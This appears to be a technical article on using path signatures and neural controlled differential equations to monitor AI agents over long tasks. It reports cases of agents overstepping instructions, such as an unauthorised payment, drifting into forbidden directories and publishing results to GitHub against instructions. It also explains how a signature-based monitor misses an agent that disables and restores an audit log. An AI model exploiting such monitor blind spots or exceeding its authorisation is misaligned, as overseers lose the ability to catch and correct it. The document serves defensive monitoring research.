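# Path signatures and neural controlled differential equations for monitoring AI agents over long tasks

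## What an agent's trajectory records and what a monitor must find in it

Path signatures and neural controlled differential equations (neural CDEs) are mathematical methods for summarising a path, a continuous curve that traces how several quantities change together. Each turns a path of any length into a fixed number of values.

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. The model outputs a command, such as one to open a file, then a surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes runs that last hours, days or even weeks, far longer than anyone will watch. Operators therefore want automatic monitors, and path methods are an obvious candidate because a run is a series of quantities changing over time. Whether these methods are suitable depends on what data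 a run records and what the monitor must find in it.

### One run and its two records

Suppose a company gives its agent a ticket to fix the monthly sales report, which counts refunds twice, and to tell the team. An uneventful run could look like this, with times in minutes and seconds from the start.

| Step | Action | What came back | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Read the ticket | Text of the complaint | 0:00 |
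| 2 | List the project's files | 212 names | 0:04 |
| 3 | Search the files for "refund" | 9 matches | 0:09 |
| 4 | Open the report script | 340 lines of code | 0:15 |
| 5 | Run the tests | 1 of 58 fails | 1:50 |
| 6 | Edit the script | Saved | 2:20 |
| 7 | Run the tests | 1 of 58 fails | 3:55 |
| 8 | Edit the script | Saved | 4:30 |
| 9 | Run the tests | All 58 pass | 6:05 |
| 10 | Send a message to the team | Delivered | 6:11 |

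Each row of this action log represents one step, which consists of the reasoning the model wrote before acting (omitted from the table), one action and the response it received. Real logs hold much more. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) lists the messages sent to the model, its replies, the tool calls and their results, and running measurements such as token counts, delays, retries and error codes.

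The other record comes from inside the model. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes, a language model computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, at each of its layers. Qwen, which makes a widely used family of open models, says its Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per vector. If step 5 took 300 tokens, storing all its activations would take 300 × 64 × 5,120 numbers, or about 98 million. Even the much smaller 4B model has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers per vector, according to Qwen.

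Researchers cut this down by choosing a layer and pooling the tokens, either by averaging their vectors or by keeping only the last one. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) pools an entire run into one vector per layer. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pools each step separately, so the refund run would become ten vectors in order. Those ten points can be joined into a path, which isn't possible with a single vector for the whole run.

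An agent's trajectory consists of its log and its activations, but a monitor often has only the log. Closed models may not expose their activations (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*). A sensible workaround is to have a second, open model read the transcript and to record that model's activations instead. *TRACES* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by design, and Yeh and colleagues do it for runs from a closed model. The second model, however, computes its activations from the transcript alone, so they can bring out patterns in the text but cannot contain anything about the agent's own computation that the text lacks.

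Standard statistical methods handle neither record well, because runs vary in length and their steps are unevenly spaced in time. Runs average about seven steps in one of the two collections that Yeh and colleagues use, and the longest run in the other has 129. A long task can exceed a hundred thousand tokens, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). The gaps in the refund run range from 4 to 95 seconds. Zheng and Yang, who operate a public service for running models, see gaps of hours or days between consecutive requests in the same piece of work, so a run that looks finished may still be waiting for its next request.

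A trajectory also mixes types of data. The number of failing tests is a quantity, but "run the tests" is a category, neither larger nor smaller than "send a message", and the ticket is free text. Someone has to decide how to turn each into a channel, which is one numerical coordinate of the path. Activations are already numbers, but in the refund run they would supply 5,120 channels and only ten points.

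Two further features of trajectories complicate path methods in particular. First, a path has a single order, but an agent may start helper agents that work at the same time, and their steps have no natural order relative to one another. Second, long-running agents rewrite their own context, for example by replacing old messages with a summary. Zheng and Yang find some such change in 80 per cent of the sessions on their service. Once a summary replaces old messages, the model's activations depend on the summary, and anything it left out can no longer influence them directly.

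### Unusual runs, mistaken steps and divergent goals

"Abnormal behaviour" covers at least three targets, and a detector built for one may be poor at the others.

An anomaly is a run or step that is unlikely under the process that produced the normal examples. An agent that opens the report script fifteen times before editing it, then finishes the job correctly, has produced a run that is odd and wasteful but otherwise fine. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts such loops and detours as anomalies, but uses the word more broadly than a statistician would, to include task failure and agents that continue when they should have stopped.

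Whether a step counts as the mistake that made a task fail depends on its consequences. Yeh and colleagues describe an agent that had to rank a project's commenters by how much they had written and name the one in 24th place. At step 7 its code grouped the comments by display name instead of email address, which merged two people who shared a name, and at step 10 the agent gave the wrong person as its answer. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the earliest step at which replacing the mistaken action with a correct one, and adjusting the later actions to match, would turn failure into success. Yeh and colleagues drop this test because annotators can seldom restart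 a recorded run from the middle, and they allow several steps to count as causes of one failure.

Under all of these definitions, some mistakes do not count. For example, the edit at step 6 of the refund run left the test failing, but the agent fixed it at step 8. A failed run may also begin with good steps, so Pan and colleagues object to labelling every step of a failed run as bad.

Goal-divergent behaviour serves an aim other than the one the user gave. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear early account of how this differs from incapacity. The researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin on the way. Their formal definition requires that the agent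 score badly on the intended goal and that its runs be more probable, on average, under a mixture of policies that each pursue some goal than under a mixture of policies that pursue none. The definition does not depend on how rare the runs are.

Jiao and Anderson describe an invoice task in which the user authorised a review but the agent issued a payment, to the right vendor and for the right amount. No single message in that run looks harmful. An agent can also diverge from its instructions gradually. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) imagine a coding agent that starts within the files it may change and slowly spreads into directories that its instructions forbid. The stray aim may come from an ordinary source. OpenAI reports that a model instructed to post its results only to Slack published them on GitHub because the public benchmark it was working on asked for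 submissions there.

An airline test shows how much the targets can differ, because one run was unexpected and scored as a failure yet served the customer within the rules. A customer asked to move a basic economy booking, and the test expected the agent to refuse because the airline does not allow changes to such bookings. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the model noticed the written policy did allow a change of cabin, so it proposed upgrading the ticket first and moving the flights afterwards. Anthropic concedes that in other settings a clever path around an intended restriction could count as gaming the rules. Distinguishing the two requires a judgement about what the airline wanted its policy to do, which cannot be made by counting how often agents take that route. The unauthorised payment is the reverse case, since it looked routine but went against what the user asked for.

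### Fitting a run into a fixed number of values

Most detectors need every run represented as a list of the same length. Averaging the steps does this but loses their order. Zheng and Yang contrast an edit, a failed test and another edit with two edits followed by a failed test. If an edit is (1, 0) and a failed test is (0, 1), both sequences average to (2/3, 1/3), even though only the first agent had responded to the failure by the end of the sequence.

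Keeping every step preserves the order, but runs with different numbers of steps then produce lists of different lengths. At 5,120 numbers a step, a ten-step run is a list of 51,200 numbers and a fourteen-step run is a list of 71,680. Padding the shorter list with zeros makes the lengths match, but it lines up step 7 of one run with step 7 of the other, even though one agent may be testing its fix at that step while the other is still reading the ticket.

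Some simpler methods capture part of the order of events. Pan and colleagues compute 31 counts, rates and indicators from the log so far, including some for repeated actions and loops. These reflect only the aspects of order that someone thought to include. Activations also carry some information about order, because a language model computes each one from the text up to that point. The vector at the last token of a transcript is therefore already a rough summary of the whole run, and extracting it takes very little compute. A path method has to improve on that vector to be worth using.

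The signature of a path is a list of numbers, called iterated integrals, that record how the path's channels moved and in what order. A fixed formula computes these numbers, so no training is needed. The length of the list depends only on the number of channels and the highest order of integral the analyst keeps, so a run of ten steps and a run of a thousand give lists of the same length.

A neural CDE keeps a hidden state, a vector of fixed size, and uses a function learned from data to update it as the path changes. The state at any moment summarizes the run up to that point.

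Both need a lot of computation when there are thousands of channels, so researchers usually shrink the activations first. The standard tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which the data vary most and keeps only the position along those. If an agent opens 1, 2 and 3 files in three runs and executes 2, 4 and 6 commands, the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6) lie on a straight line, so one number, the distance along the line, can replace two without loss. Yeh and colleagues use PCA to reduce 5,120 numbers per step to 64.

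The directions PCA discards may be the ones a monitor needs. Suppose a fourth run opens 4 files and runs 3 commands. It lies well off the line, but the nearest point on the line is (2, 4), which is also the average run. PCA with one direction therefore makes this unusual run look like the most typical one.

### Training a detector and scoring it

One-class detectors learn from normal examples alone, while supervised detectors learn from labelled examples of both normal and harmful runs. If 100 ordinary runs of the ticket agent each open between 1 and 9 files, a one-class detector fitted to them would flag a run that opens 40, even though it was fitted without any harmful examples. If people then label 20 more runs as harmful, and in 18 of those the agent wrote to an address outside the company, a supervised detector trained on all 120 runs can learn to rely on the address rather than the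 file count.

The obstacle to training a detector is getting labelled runs. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total annotating 184 failed runs for Zhang and colleagues. Liu and colleagues avoid most of this work by planting errors in good runs, so they know where each error is. However, a detector trained this way may learn to recognise planted errors and not the ones agents make on their own. Li and colleagues label only whole runs as safe or unsafe, and train their detector to give a score after every step.

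One-class learning does not need labelled errors, but it still needs a definition of normal behaviour. Yeh and colleagues treat a run as normal if it succeeded, judged by its final outcome. This is reasonable for finding mistakes but riskier for finding divergent goals, because a run that reached the right answer by forbidden means would enter the training data as an example of good behaviour.

Either kind of detector usually produces a score and raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose that 10 of 100 runs are anomalous and the detector flags 17 runs, 8 anomalous and 9 normal. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 8/17, or 0.47. Recall, the share of anomalies the detector catches, is 8/10, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80) = 0.59. The false-alarm rate, the share of normal runs the detector flags, is 9/90, or 10 per cent.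 Precision, unlike the false-alarm rate, drops when anomalies become rarer, even if the detector stays the same.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, with ties counting as half. If two anomalies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three normal cases score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the anomaly scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

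All these measures can be applied to steps or to whole runs, and the two uses are easy to confuse. If steps 7 and 8 of a failed run are mistaken and a detector flags steps 7, 9 and 10, its precision on that run is 1/3 and its recall is 1/2. Yeh and colleagues score their detector on the steps of runs already known to have failed, then average over the runs. A high AUROC on this test means that the detector ranks the bad steps of a failed run above the good ones, but the test doesn't measure whether it could pick out the failed run from a thousand successful ones.

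## What the signature of a path keeps and what it discards

A path's signature omits some facts about the path, no matter how many iterated integrals an analyst keeps. For anyone monitoring an agent, the most worrying omission is an action that the agent takes and then exactly undoes.

### The order of two actions

Chevyrev and Kormilitzin (2016), in *A Primer on the Signature Method in Machine Learning*, build up the integrals one order at a time. Let X[i](t) be the value of channel i at time t, on a path that runs from time 0 to time T. The first-order integral S(i) is the net change in channel i, X[i](T) − X[i](0). The second-order integral for channels i and j is

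S(i, j) = ∫ (X[i](t) − X[i](0)) dX[j](t), with t running from 0 to T.

The second-order term S(i, j) multiplies each small movement of channel j by how far channel i has moved by then, and adds up the results. Higher-order terms repeat this operation, so S(i₁, …, iₖ) integrates the running value of S(i₁, …, iₖ₋₁) against the movement of channel iₖ. By convention, the signature begins with the number 1, followed by all the first-order terms, all the second-order terms and so on without end. In practice, people stop at some order N, called the truncation level.

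Suppose channel 1 counts the files an agent has read and channel 2 counts the messages it has sent. If the agent reads a file and then sends a message, its path goes from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1). The file count has already risen by 1 when the message count changes, so S(1, 2) = 1 × 1 = 1. The message count is still zero when the file count changes, so S(2, 1) = 0. If the agent sends the message first, the path reaches the same endpoint through (0, 1).

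| Term | Read, then send | Send, then read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S(1) | 1 | 1 |
| S(2) | 1 | 1 |
| S(1, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| S(1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| S(2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| S(2, 2) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Signed area | +1/2 | −1/2 |

The difference matters to a monitor because only the agent that read first could have put the file's contents in its message. The last row is half the difference between S(1, 2) and S(2, 1). It is the signed area between the path and the straight line joining its ends, and the sign depends on which side of the line the path takes. *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) interprets a positive value to mean that channel 1 typically moves before channel 2. In a longer run of single reads and sends, S(1, 2) counts the pairs in which a read comes before a send. For example, the run "read, send, read, read, send" has four such pairs and two in the opposite order, so its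 signed area is +1.

Order can matter even when the signed area is zero. The run "read, send, read" has one read-before-send pair and one send-before-read pair, so its area is zero, the same as if both counts had risen together in a straight line. The third-order term S(1, 2, 1) distinguishes the two paths, since it is 1 for the run and 2/3 for the straight line.

### Properties that a monitor can use

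Chen's identity gives the signature of two paths joined end to end as the product of their signatures, using a product in which order matters. At second order, S(i, j) for the joined path is S(i, j) for the first part, plus S(i) for the first part times S(j) for the second, plus S(i, j) for the second part. For a straight segment in which channel i moves by vᵢ, S(i) = vᵢ and S(i, j) = vᵢvⱼ/2. After the agent has read its file, S(1) = 1 and S(1, 2) = 0. The message segment has S(2) = 1 and S(1, 2) = 0, so appending it changes S(1, 2) to 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 = 1, as in the table.

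A monitor can therefore update its summary live, using only the current signature and the latest movement. At a fixed truncation level, the thousandth step takes no more computation than the second. Cass and Salvi (2024) also prove, in *Lecture Notes on Rough Paths and Applications to Machine Learning*, that the signature of a path run backwards is the inverse of the original signature. A monitor that stored the signatures at steps 400 and 500 can multiply the inverse of the first by the second to get the signature of the stretch between them, without going back to the log.

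The signature does not depend on how fast the path moves. In the refund run of the previous section, the first test result arrived 95 seconds after the step before it. If a faster machine had returned it in ten, the signature of the action counts would be the same. Extra recordings along a straight piece of the path don't change the signature either, which is why signatures suit data recorded at uneven times. *The Signature Kernel is the solution of a Goursat PDE* (Salvi, Cass and colleagues, 2020) presents this invariance as a strength, because a model would otherwise have to learn to ignore infinitely many possible changes of speed. For monitoring it can also be a weakness, because an agent that starts waiting until nobody is in the office before sending each message has the same signature as one that sends its messages at once.

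The shuffle identity turns any product of two terms into a sum of higher-order terms. The simplest case is S(1) × S(2) = S(1, 2) + S(2, 1), which in the example is 1 × 1 = 1 + 0. The general rule sums over every way of interleaving the two lists of channel numbers while keeping each list in order, like shuffling two packs of cards together. For example, S(1, 2) × S(1) = 2 S(1, 1, 2) + S(1, 2, 1). This lets a detector that only computes a weighted sum of signature terms still respond to combinations, such as many reads together with many messages.

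Terms of high order eventually become small. For a path of total length L, the terms of order k have size at most Lᵏ/k!, a bound that Cass and Salvi call factorial decay. The read-then-send path has length 2, so the bound is 0.27 at order 5 and 0.0003 at order 10. For a run of twenty unit moves, however, the bound is about 2.8 million at order 10 and first falls below 1 at order 52. Scaling the path down makes the high orders small sooner, but small terms can still hold the information that separates two runs. Morrill, Fermanian and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalised Signature Method for Multivariate Time Series Feature Extraction*, note that learning typically benefits from rescaling the terms to a similar size.

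These facts lead to the main theoretical argument for using signatures in machine learning, the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function that assigns a number to each path in a compact set, and any tolerance above zero, some weighted sum of finitely many signature terms stays within that tolerance of the function for every path in the set. The proof in Cass and Salvi applies the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a general result about approximating functions. Weighted sums of signature terms have the three properties that theorem requires. They include the constants, because the signature starts with 1. The product of two weighted sums is again a weighted sum, by the shuffle identity. And if two paths have different signatures, at least one term differs between them.

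If the harmfulness of a run is a continuous function of its path, then a weighted sum of signature terms can approximate it on any compact set of paths, and no more complicated model is needed there in principle. The paths shorter than some fixed limit form a compact set once retraced pieces are removed, but the set of all paths does not. Cass and Salvi show that for any probability distribution over paths, some compact set holds all but an arbitrarily small share of the probability. This is reassuring for predicting typical runs, but less so for detecting anomalies, which may well fall outside the compact set.

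### Actions that the agent undoes

Two different paths can have the same signature. According to *The insertion method to invert the signature of a path* (2023), the signature discards the path's starting position, its timing and any "tree-like piece", which informally means a stretch that retraces itself backward.

Suppose one channel records whether an audit log is on (0) or off (−1), and a second counts messages. The agent switches the log off and then on again without sending any messages, so its path goes from (0, 0) to (−1, 0) and back. The net change is zero. By Chen's identity, S(1, 1) is 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0, and every higher term is zero too. The signature is therefore 1 followed by zeros, the same as if the agent had done nothing.

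If the agent sends a message while the log is off, the path encloses some area and the episode shows up in the signature, with S(1, 2) = −1, S(2, 1) = 1 and a signed area of −1. The cancellation happens only when no other channel changes while the log is off. If the agent instead copied a database during that time, and no channel recorded database access, the signature would contain no trace of the episode the monitor was meant to catch.

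Hambly and Lyons (2006), in *Uniqueness for the signature of a path of bounded variation*, determined exactly which continuous paths of finite length share a signature, extending Chen's earlier result for paths made of well-behaved pieces. Their definition of tree-like uses a height function h that is never negative and is zero at both ends of the path. The path is tree-like if the distance between its positions at any two times s and t is at most h(s) + h(t) minus twice the lowest height between those times. An ant that walks over a tree and returns to the ground follows such a path, because to get from one twig to another it must come down to the fork where they meet. For the audit log, h is the distance of the switch from its starting position.

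Hambly and Lyons prove that two paths have the same signature if and only if following one forwards and then the other backwards gives a tree-like path. They also prove that, ignoring starting point and speed, exactly one of the paths with a given signature is shortest, and it has no retraced pieces.

Adding time as a channel solves the problem because time always increases, so the path cannot retrace itself. If the log goes off at minute 1 and comes back on at minute 4, integrating the switch against time gives S(switch, time) = −3, whose size is the number of minutes without logging. More generally, Cass and Salvi prove that if two paths start at the same point and share a channel that always increases, they have equal signatures only if they are identical. The proof uses the terms that contain time repeatedly. These terms fix the integral of every power of time multiplied by each of the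 other channels, and together these integrals determine a continuous curve.

With a time channel, a change that is later reversed leaves a term in the signature proportional to how long the change lasted. A script that switched the log off and on again within a tenth of a second would produce a term of about −0.002, which a detector could easily miss. Cumulative counts work better here. With one channel counting the times the agent has switched the log off and another counting the times it has switched it on, the episode runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1), and S(1, 2) is 1 however quickly it happened. Because counts never fall, the changes cannot cancel. The components of an activation can rise and fall, and so can their running totals, so a path of activations needs a channel for time or the step number.

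### Changing the path before taking its signature

Adding time as a coordinate is one of several transforms that analysts apply to the recorded points before computing the signature. Morrill and colleagues call these transforms augmentations and define them exactly.

The signature depends only on changes along a path, so two runs whose activations move in the same way from different starting values have the same signature. The basepoint transform distinguishes them by adding a point at zero to the beginning of the path, which makes the jump from zero to the first value part of the path. The invisibility-reset transform also preserves the starting value. It adds a channel that equals 1 throughout the run, drops it to 0 at the end, and then moves all the other channels to zero. According to Morrill and colleagues, the resulting signature still contains the original one, which is not true of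 the basepoint version, but the extra channel increases the computation required.

The lead-lag transform pairs each value with the one before it. A series x₁, x₂, x₃ becomes the two-channel path (x₁, x₁), (x₂, x₁), (x₂, x₂), (x₃, x₂), (x₃, x₃), in which the leading copy always moves first. Each change therefore makes a triangle, and the signed area of the whole path is half the sum of the squared changes (Chevyrev and Kormilitzin derive this, with a sign that depends on which copy comes first). Suppose an agent's count of failing tests goes 3, 0, 3, 0, 3 as it repeatedly repairs and breaks the code. Without the transform, this single channel has a trivial signature because its net change is zero, so its signature matches that of an agent whose count stays at 3. With the transform, the area is 18 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

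Morrill and colleagues tested these choices on 26 collections of time series, including recordings of human movement, speech and brain activity. They compared six combinations of the time, basepoint and invisibility-reset transforms, and time with basepoint had the best average rank. Using no transform, or basepoint alone, did significantly worse than the rest. Lead-lag was usually a good choice but not significantly better than leaving it out, and leaving out time seemed better for brain recordings. None of the data came from software agents, so the ranking is only a starting point for them.

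### Removing redundancy and averaging over runs

The shuffle identity implies that some terms of the signature are redundant, since S(1), S(2) and S(1, 2) determine S(2, 1), S(1, 1) and S(2, 2). The log-signature removes this redundancy. It is the logarithm of the signature, computed with the same power series as for ordinary numbers but with the order-sensitive product. Its second-order terms are the signed areas. Up to order 2, the log-signature has three numbers instead of the six in the table. It is (1, 1, 1/2) for read-then-send and (1, 1, −1/2) for send-then-read.

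The log-signature has fewer terms than the signature, but weighted sums of its terms can no longer approximate every continuous function of the path. For example, they cannot express S(1, 2), which is half the product of S(1) and S(2), plus the area. A neural network can learn such products, but a linear detector cannot. Morrill and colleagues compared the two forms, each at its best truncation level for the dataset, and found that the full signature did significantly better.

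A monitor also needs a description of normal behaviour across many runs. A natural candidate is the average of their signatures, called the expected signature. It describes a random path much as a list of moments (mean, variance and so on) describes a random number. Under suitable conditions, it determines the whole probability distribution. Cass and Salvi prove this for distributions over finitely many signatures by showing that distinct signatures are always linearly independent, so only one mixture can produce a given average.

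Low-order averages can also mislead. If half of all runs read and then send, and the other half send and then read, S(1, 2) and S(2, 1) both average 1/2. A single run in which both counts rose together would have first- and second-order terms equal to the mixture's averages. The two cases differ at third order, where S(1, 1, 2) averages 1/4 over the mixture and is 1/6 for the single run.

### Comparing two runs without listing their terms

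Many methods need only a similarity score for each pair of runs. The signature kernel provides one by multiplying each term of one run's signature by the matching term of the other's and adding up the products over all orders. This sum has infinitely many terms, but Salvi and colleagues found a way to compute it.

Let k(s, t) be the kernel between path x up to time s and path y up to time t. If either path has not yet started, its signature is 1 followed by zeros, so k = 1. A signature grows by multiplication with each new movement of its path, and the inner product of two such products splits into the old kernel times the inner product of the two movements. Adding up all these contributions gives

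k(s, t) = 1 + ∫∫ k(p, q) ⟨x′(p), y′(q)⟩ dp dq,

where p runs from the start of x to s, q runs from the start of y to t, and ⟨x′(p), y′(q)⟩ is the inner product of the two velocities. Differentiating once in s and once in t turns this into a partial differential equation:

∂²k/∂s∂t = ⟨x′(s), y′(t)⟩ k.

A computer solves the equation for k on a grid with one path along each side, starting from the edges where k = 1. For runs of ten and fourteen recorded points, the basic grid has 9 × 13 = 117 cells, though a solver may subdivide them for accuracy. The number of channels matters only when computing the inner products, so the method is practical with 5,120 channels, whereas listing even the third-order terms of the signature would take more than a hundred billion numbers.

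In the read-then-send example, which can be solved exactly, the path scores 5.20 against itself and 3.56, or 68 per cent as much, against send-then-read. The score includes every order, so there is no truncation level to choose, but the high orders still contribute little when the movements are small. *Numerical Schemes for Signature Kernels* (2025) gives newer power-series methods for solving the equation for paths made of straight segments.

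Salvi and colleagues also show that the inner product of movements can come from another similarity score κ that compares single points. For consecutive points a, a′ on one path and b, b′ on the other, the inner product becomes κ(a′, b′) − κ(a, b′) − κ(a′, b) + κ(a, b). This could be useful for action logs, because κ could compare two commands or two pieces of text directly, without first turning each step into a short list of numbers. The main drawback is that every run must be compared with every other, so a thousand runs require solving about half a million equations. Tóth (2024), in *Scalable Machine Learning Algorithms using Path Signatures*, reduces this computation by replacing the exact kernel with features built from random projections.

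### The truncation level, the data and the choice of channels

None of these theorems gives the truncation level that a particular task requires. The runs "read, send, send, read" and "send, read, read, send" both have two reads and two sends, and both have S(1, 2) = S(2, 1) = 2, so they agree on every term up to order 2. They differ at order 3, where S(1, 2, 1) is 2 for the first run and 0 for the second. Cass and Salvi describe how to continue the pattern by joining the two runs in both orders, which gives two eight-action runs that agree up to order 3. Joining those two runs in the same way gives sixteen-action runs that agree up to order 4, and so on.

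Conversely, Hambly and Lyons prove that two runs must be identical if their signatures agree up to a high enough order. For two runs of ten such actions each, their bound implies that order 47 is enough. They say that the bound is not the best possible. With two channels, a signature has about 141 trillion terms at order 47 alone. In practice, people choose the highest order to compute by testing several on held-out data.

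The approximation theorem guarantees that good weights exist, but it does not show how to find them from examples. With five channels and a truncation level of 4, a linear detector has 781 weights to fit, and Zhang and colleagues' annotated collection has only 184 runs. Cass and Salvi point out that a least-squares fit has no unique solution when there are more weights than examples, so the analyst has to add a penalty that favours small or sparse weights. Whether the penalty selects the right solution depends on the task.

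The theorems also cover only functions of the path, and the path contains only what someone chose to record. Suppose the channels count files read, payments made and messages sent. The run in Jiao and Anderson's invoice case, which includes an unauthorised payment, can then trace exactly the same path as a run in which the user authorised the payment. The two signatures are equal at every order, so no detector that works from them can tell the runs apart, however much data it has. To distinguish them, the path would need a separate channel for the user's instruction.

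## How a neural controlled differential equation reads a path

A neural CDE is a continuous version of a recurrent neural network. It learns from examples which features of a path to keep, whereas a signature's features are fixed.

### From a recurrent network to an equation

A recurrent network has a hidden state z and updates it whenever a new observation x arrives. One common form of the update is

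zⱼ₊₁ = zⱼ + h(zⱼ, xⱼ),

where h is a neural network. The network makes one such update per observation, whether the previous one came four seconds ago or four days ago. A neural CDE instead scales each update by how far the path X has moved:

zⱼ₊₁ = zⱼ + f(zⱼ)(Xⱼ₊₁ − Xⱼ).

The output of the network f is a matrix with one row for each component of the state and one column for each channel. If only channel 2 moves, and it moves by 0.5, the state changes by half of column 2. As the movements get smaller and more numerous, the sum of the updates becomes an integral:

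z(t) = z(0) + ∫ f(z(s)) dX(s), with s running from 0 to t.

Kidger, Morrill and colleagues introduced this equation as the neural CDE in *Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series* (2020). The path "controls" the equation in the sense that the state changes only when the path does.

An earlier model, the neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), has ds in place of dX(s). Once training has fixed f, a neural ODE's starting value determines every later state. If it started from the text of the refund ticket, it would reach the same state at minute six whether the agent had repaired the report script or deleted it.

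Another option is to give the network the current value of the path as an input, so that the state follows ∫ h(z, X) ds. Kidger and colleagues prove that a neural CDE can represent any model of this kind exactly, but that these models cannot represent every neural CDE. For example, a neural CDE can copy its input path into its state, which these models cannot do in general.

### Computing the state

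To process a run, a program joins the recorded points into a path and applies a small network to the first point to get the starting state. It then evaluates f at the current state, multiplies the resulting matrix by the path's rate of change dX/dt, and passes the product to a numerical solver, which advances the state by a small step. The program repeats this until the end of the run. A weighted sum of the state's components gives the output, such as an anomaly score, at the end of the run or at any earlier point.

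We can work out two steps by hand. As in the previous section, let channel 1 count the files an agent has read and channel 2 the messages it has sent. Let the state z be a single number that starts at 0, and let f(z) = (1, z), although in practice f would be a trained network. Euler's method, the simplest solver, applies the update rule above once per action.

| | Read, then send | Send, then read |
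| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| After the first action | 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 |
| After the second action | 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 |

The final state depends on the order of the actions, even though both paths end at (1, 1). The exact solutions are e (about 2.72) and 1. Euler's method gives 2 instead of 2.72 because it holds f constant during each step, while f actually grows with z. Splitting each action into two half-steps gives a closer estimate of 2.25.

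The state of a neural CDE responds only to movements of the path, so it misses the same information as the signature, and adding a time channel and cumulative counts helps in the same way. The starting network supplies the path's first value to the state. Kidger and colleagues also add a channel that counts how often each quantity has been measured, because this can be informative. For instance, doctors may take more readings from patients they are worried about.

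The main computational burden is the size of the matrix. The number of weights in the last layer of f is the width of the layer before it, times the size of the state, times the number of channels. If the first two are both 64, a path of 5,120 activation components plus time needs about 21 million weights in that layer alone. Reducing the activations to 64 components with PCA brings this down to about 266,000. Kidger and colleagues tried building the matrix from two vectors, which needs fewer weights, but it made classification worse. In *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022), Kidger reports anecdotally that keeping only about 1 per cent of the layer's weights often still works well.

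Training a neural CDE needs relatively little memory. A recurrent network normally stores its intermediate results at every step, so its memory use grows with the length of the run multiplied by the memory for one step. A neural CDE can instead recompute those results by solving its equation backwards, so its memory use grows with the length of the run plus the memory for one step. However, some equations become unstable when solved in reverse.

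### How the state relates to the signature

In the worked example, z equals the change in channel 1 plus the integral of z against channel 2. Substituting this expression for z into itself over and over gives

z = S(1) + S(1, 2) + S(1, 2, 2) + S(1, 2, 2, 2) + …

For read-then-send, the terms are 1, 1, 1/2, 1/6 and so on, which add up to e. For send-then-read, every term after the first is zero, so the sum is 1. The final state is therefore a weighted sum of signature terms.

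The same is true of every linear CDE, in which column i of f is a fixed matrix Aᵢ times the state. *Theoretical Foundations of Deep Selective State-Space Models* (Muca Cirone, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula. When the path alone drives the equation, the term S(i₁, …, iₖ) has the coefficient Aᵢₖ⋯Aᵢ₁z(0), and the state is the sum of the terms of all orders, each multiplied by its coefficient. There is no truncation level to choose, but the coefficients cannot be set independently. With two channels and a state of ten numbers, the 200 entries of two matrices and the ten starting values determine infinitely many coefficients. Training those entries amounts to choosing which combinations of signature terms the state holds.

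When f is not linear, the relationship holds only approximately and over short stretches. The change in the state is roughly the sum of fᵢ(z) S(i) over all channels, plus second-order terms that multiply S(i, j) by the rate at which fⱼ changes in the direction fᵢ. The coefficients of S(i) and S(i, j) depend on the current state, so earlier events can affect what the model keeps from the next stretch. For example, a trained f could respond weakly to outgoing messages until the agent opens a file of passwords, and strongly afterwards.

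Kidger and colleagues use signatures to prove that neural CDEs with a linear output are also universal approximators on suitable collections of time series. The truncated signature is itself the solution of a CDE, because each term is the integral of a lower-order term against one channel. A large enough hidden state can therefore hold the signature up to any chosen order, and a weighted sum of its terms can approximate the target function. Finally, they replace the exact f of that CDE with a neural network that approximates it.

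This construction is impractical. With five channels plus time and a truncation level of 4, the state would need 1,555 components. As with signatures, the theorem guarantees only that good weights exist. The theorem also restricts the data. The largest value in a series, divided by the cube of the smallest gap between observations, must stay below one limit for the whole collection. Any finite set of runs with distinct timestamps satisfies this, but reducing the smallest gap from a second to a millisecond makes the quantity a billion times larger. Still, Kidger points out that gated recurrent units (GRUs), a popular kind of recurrent network, often perform well although they are not universal approximators.

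*Universal Time Series Generation with Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) extends the guarantee from functions to probability distributions. If a model's output stays within a given distance of a target function's output for every input, then feeding both the same random inputs produces output distributions that are also close. This matters for one-class learning, where a detector may need to model how normal runs vary. The inputs must still lie in a compact set.

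### Joining the points without using the future

A neural CDE needs a value of the path at every moment, but a log contains values only at certain times. Kidger and colleagues joined the points with natural cubic splines, smooth curves in which every piece depends on every point. They acknowledge that this prevents live use, because the path at any moment depends on later observations.

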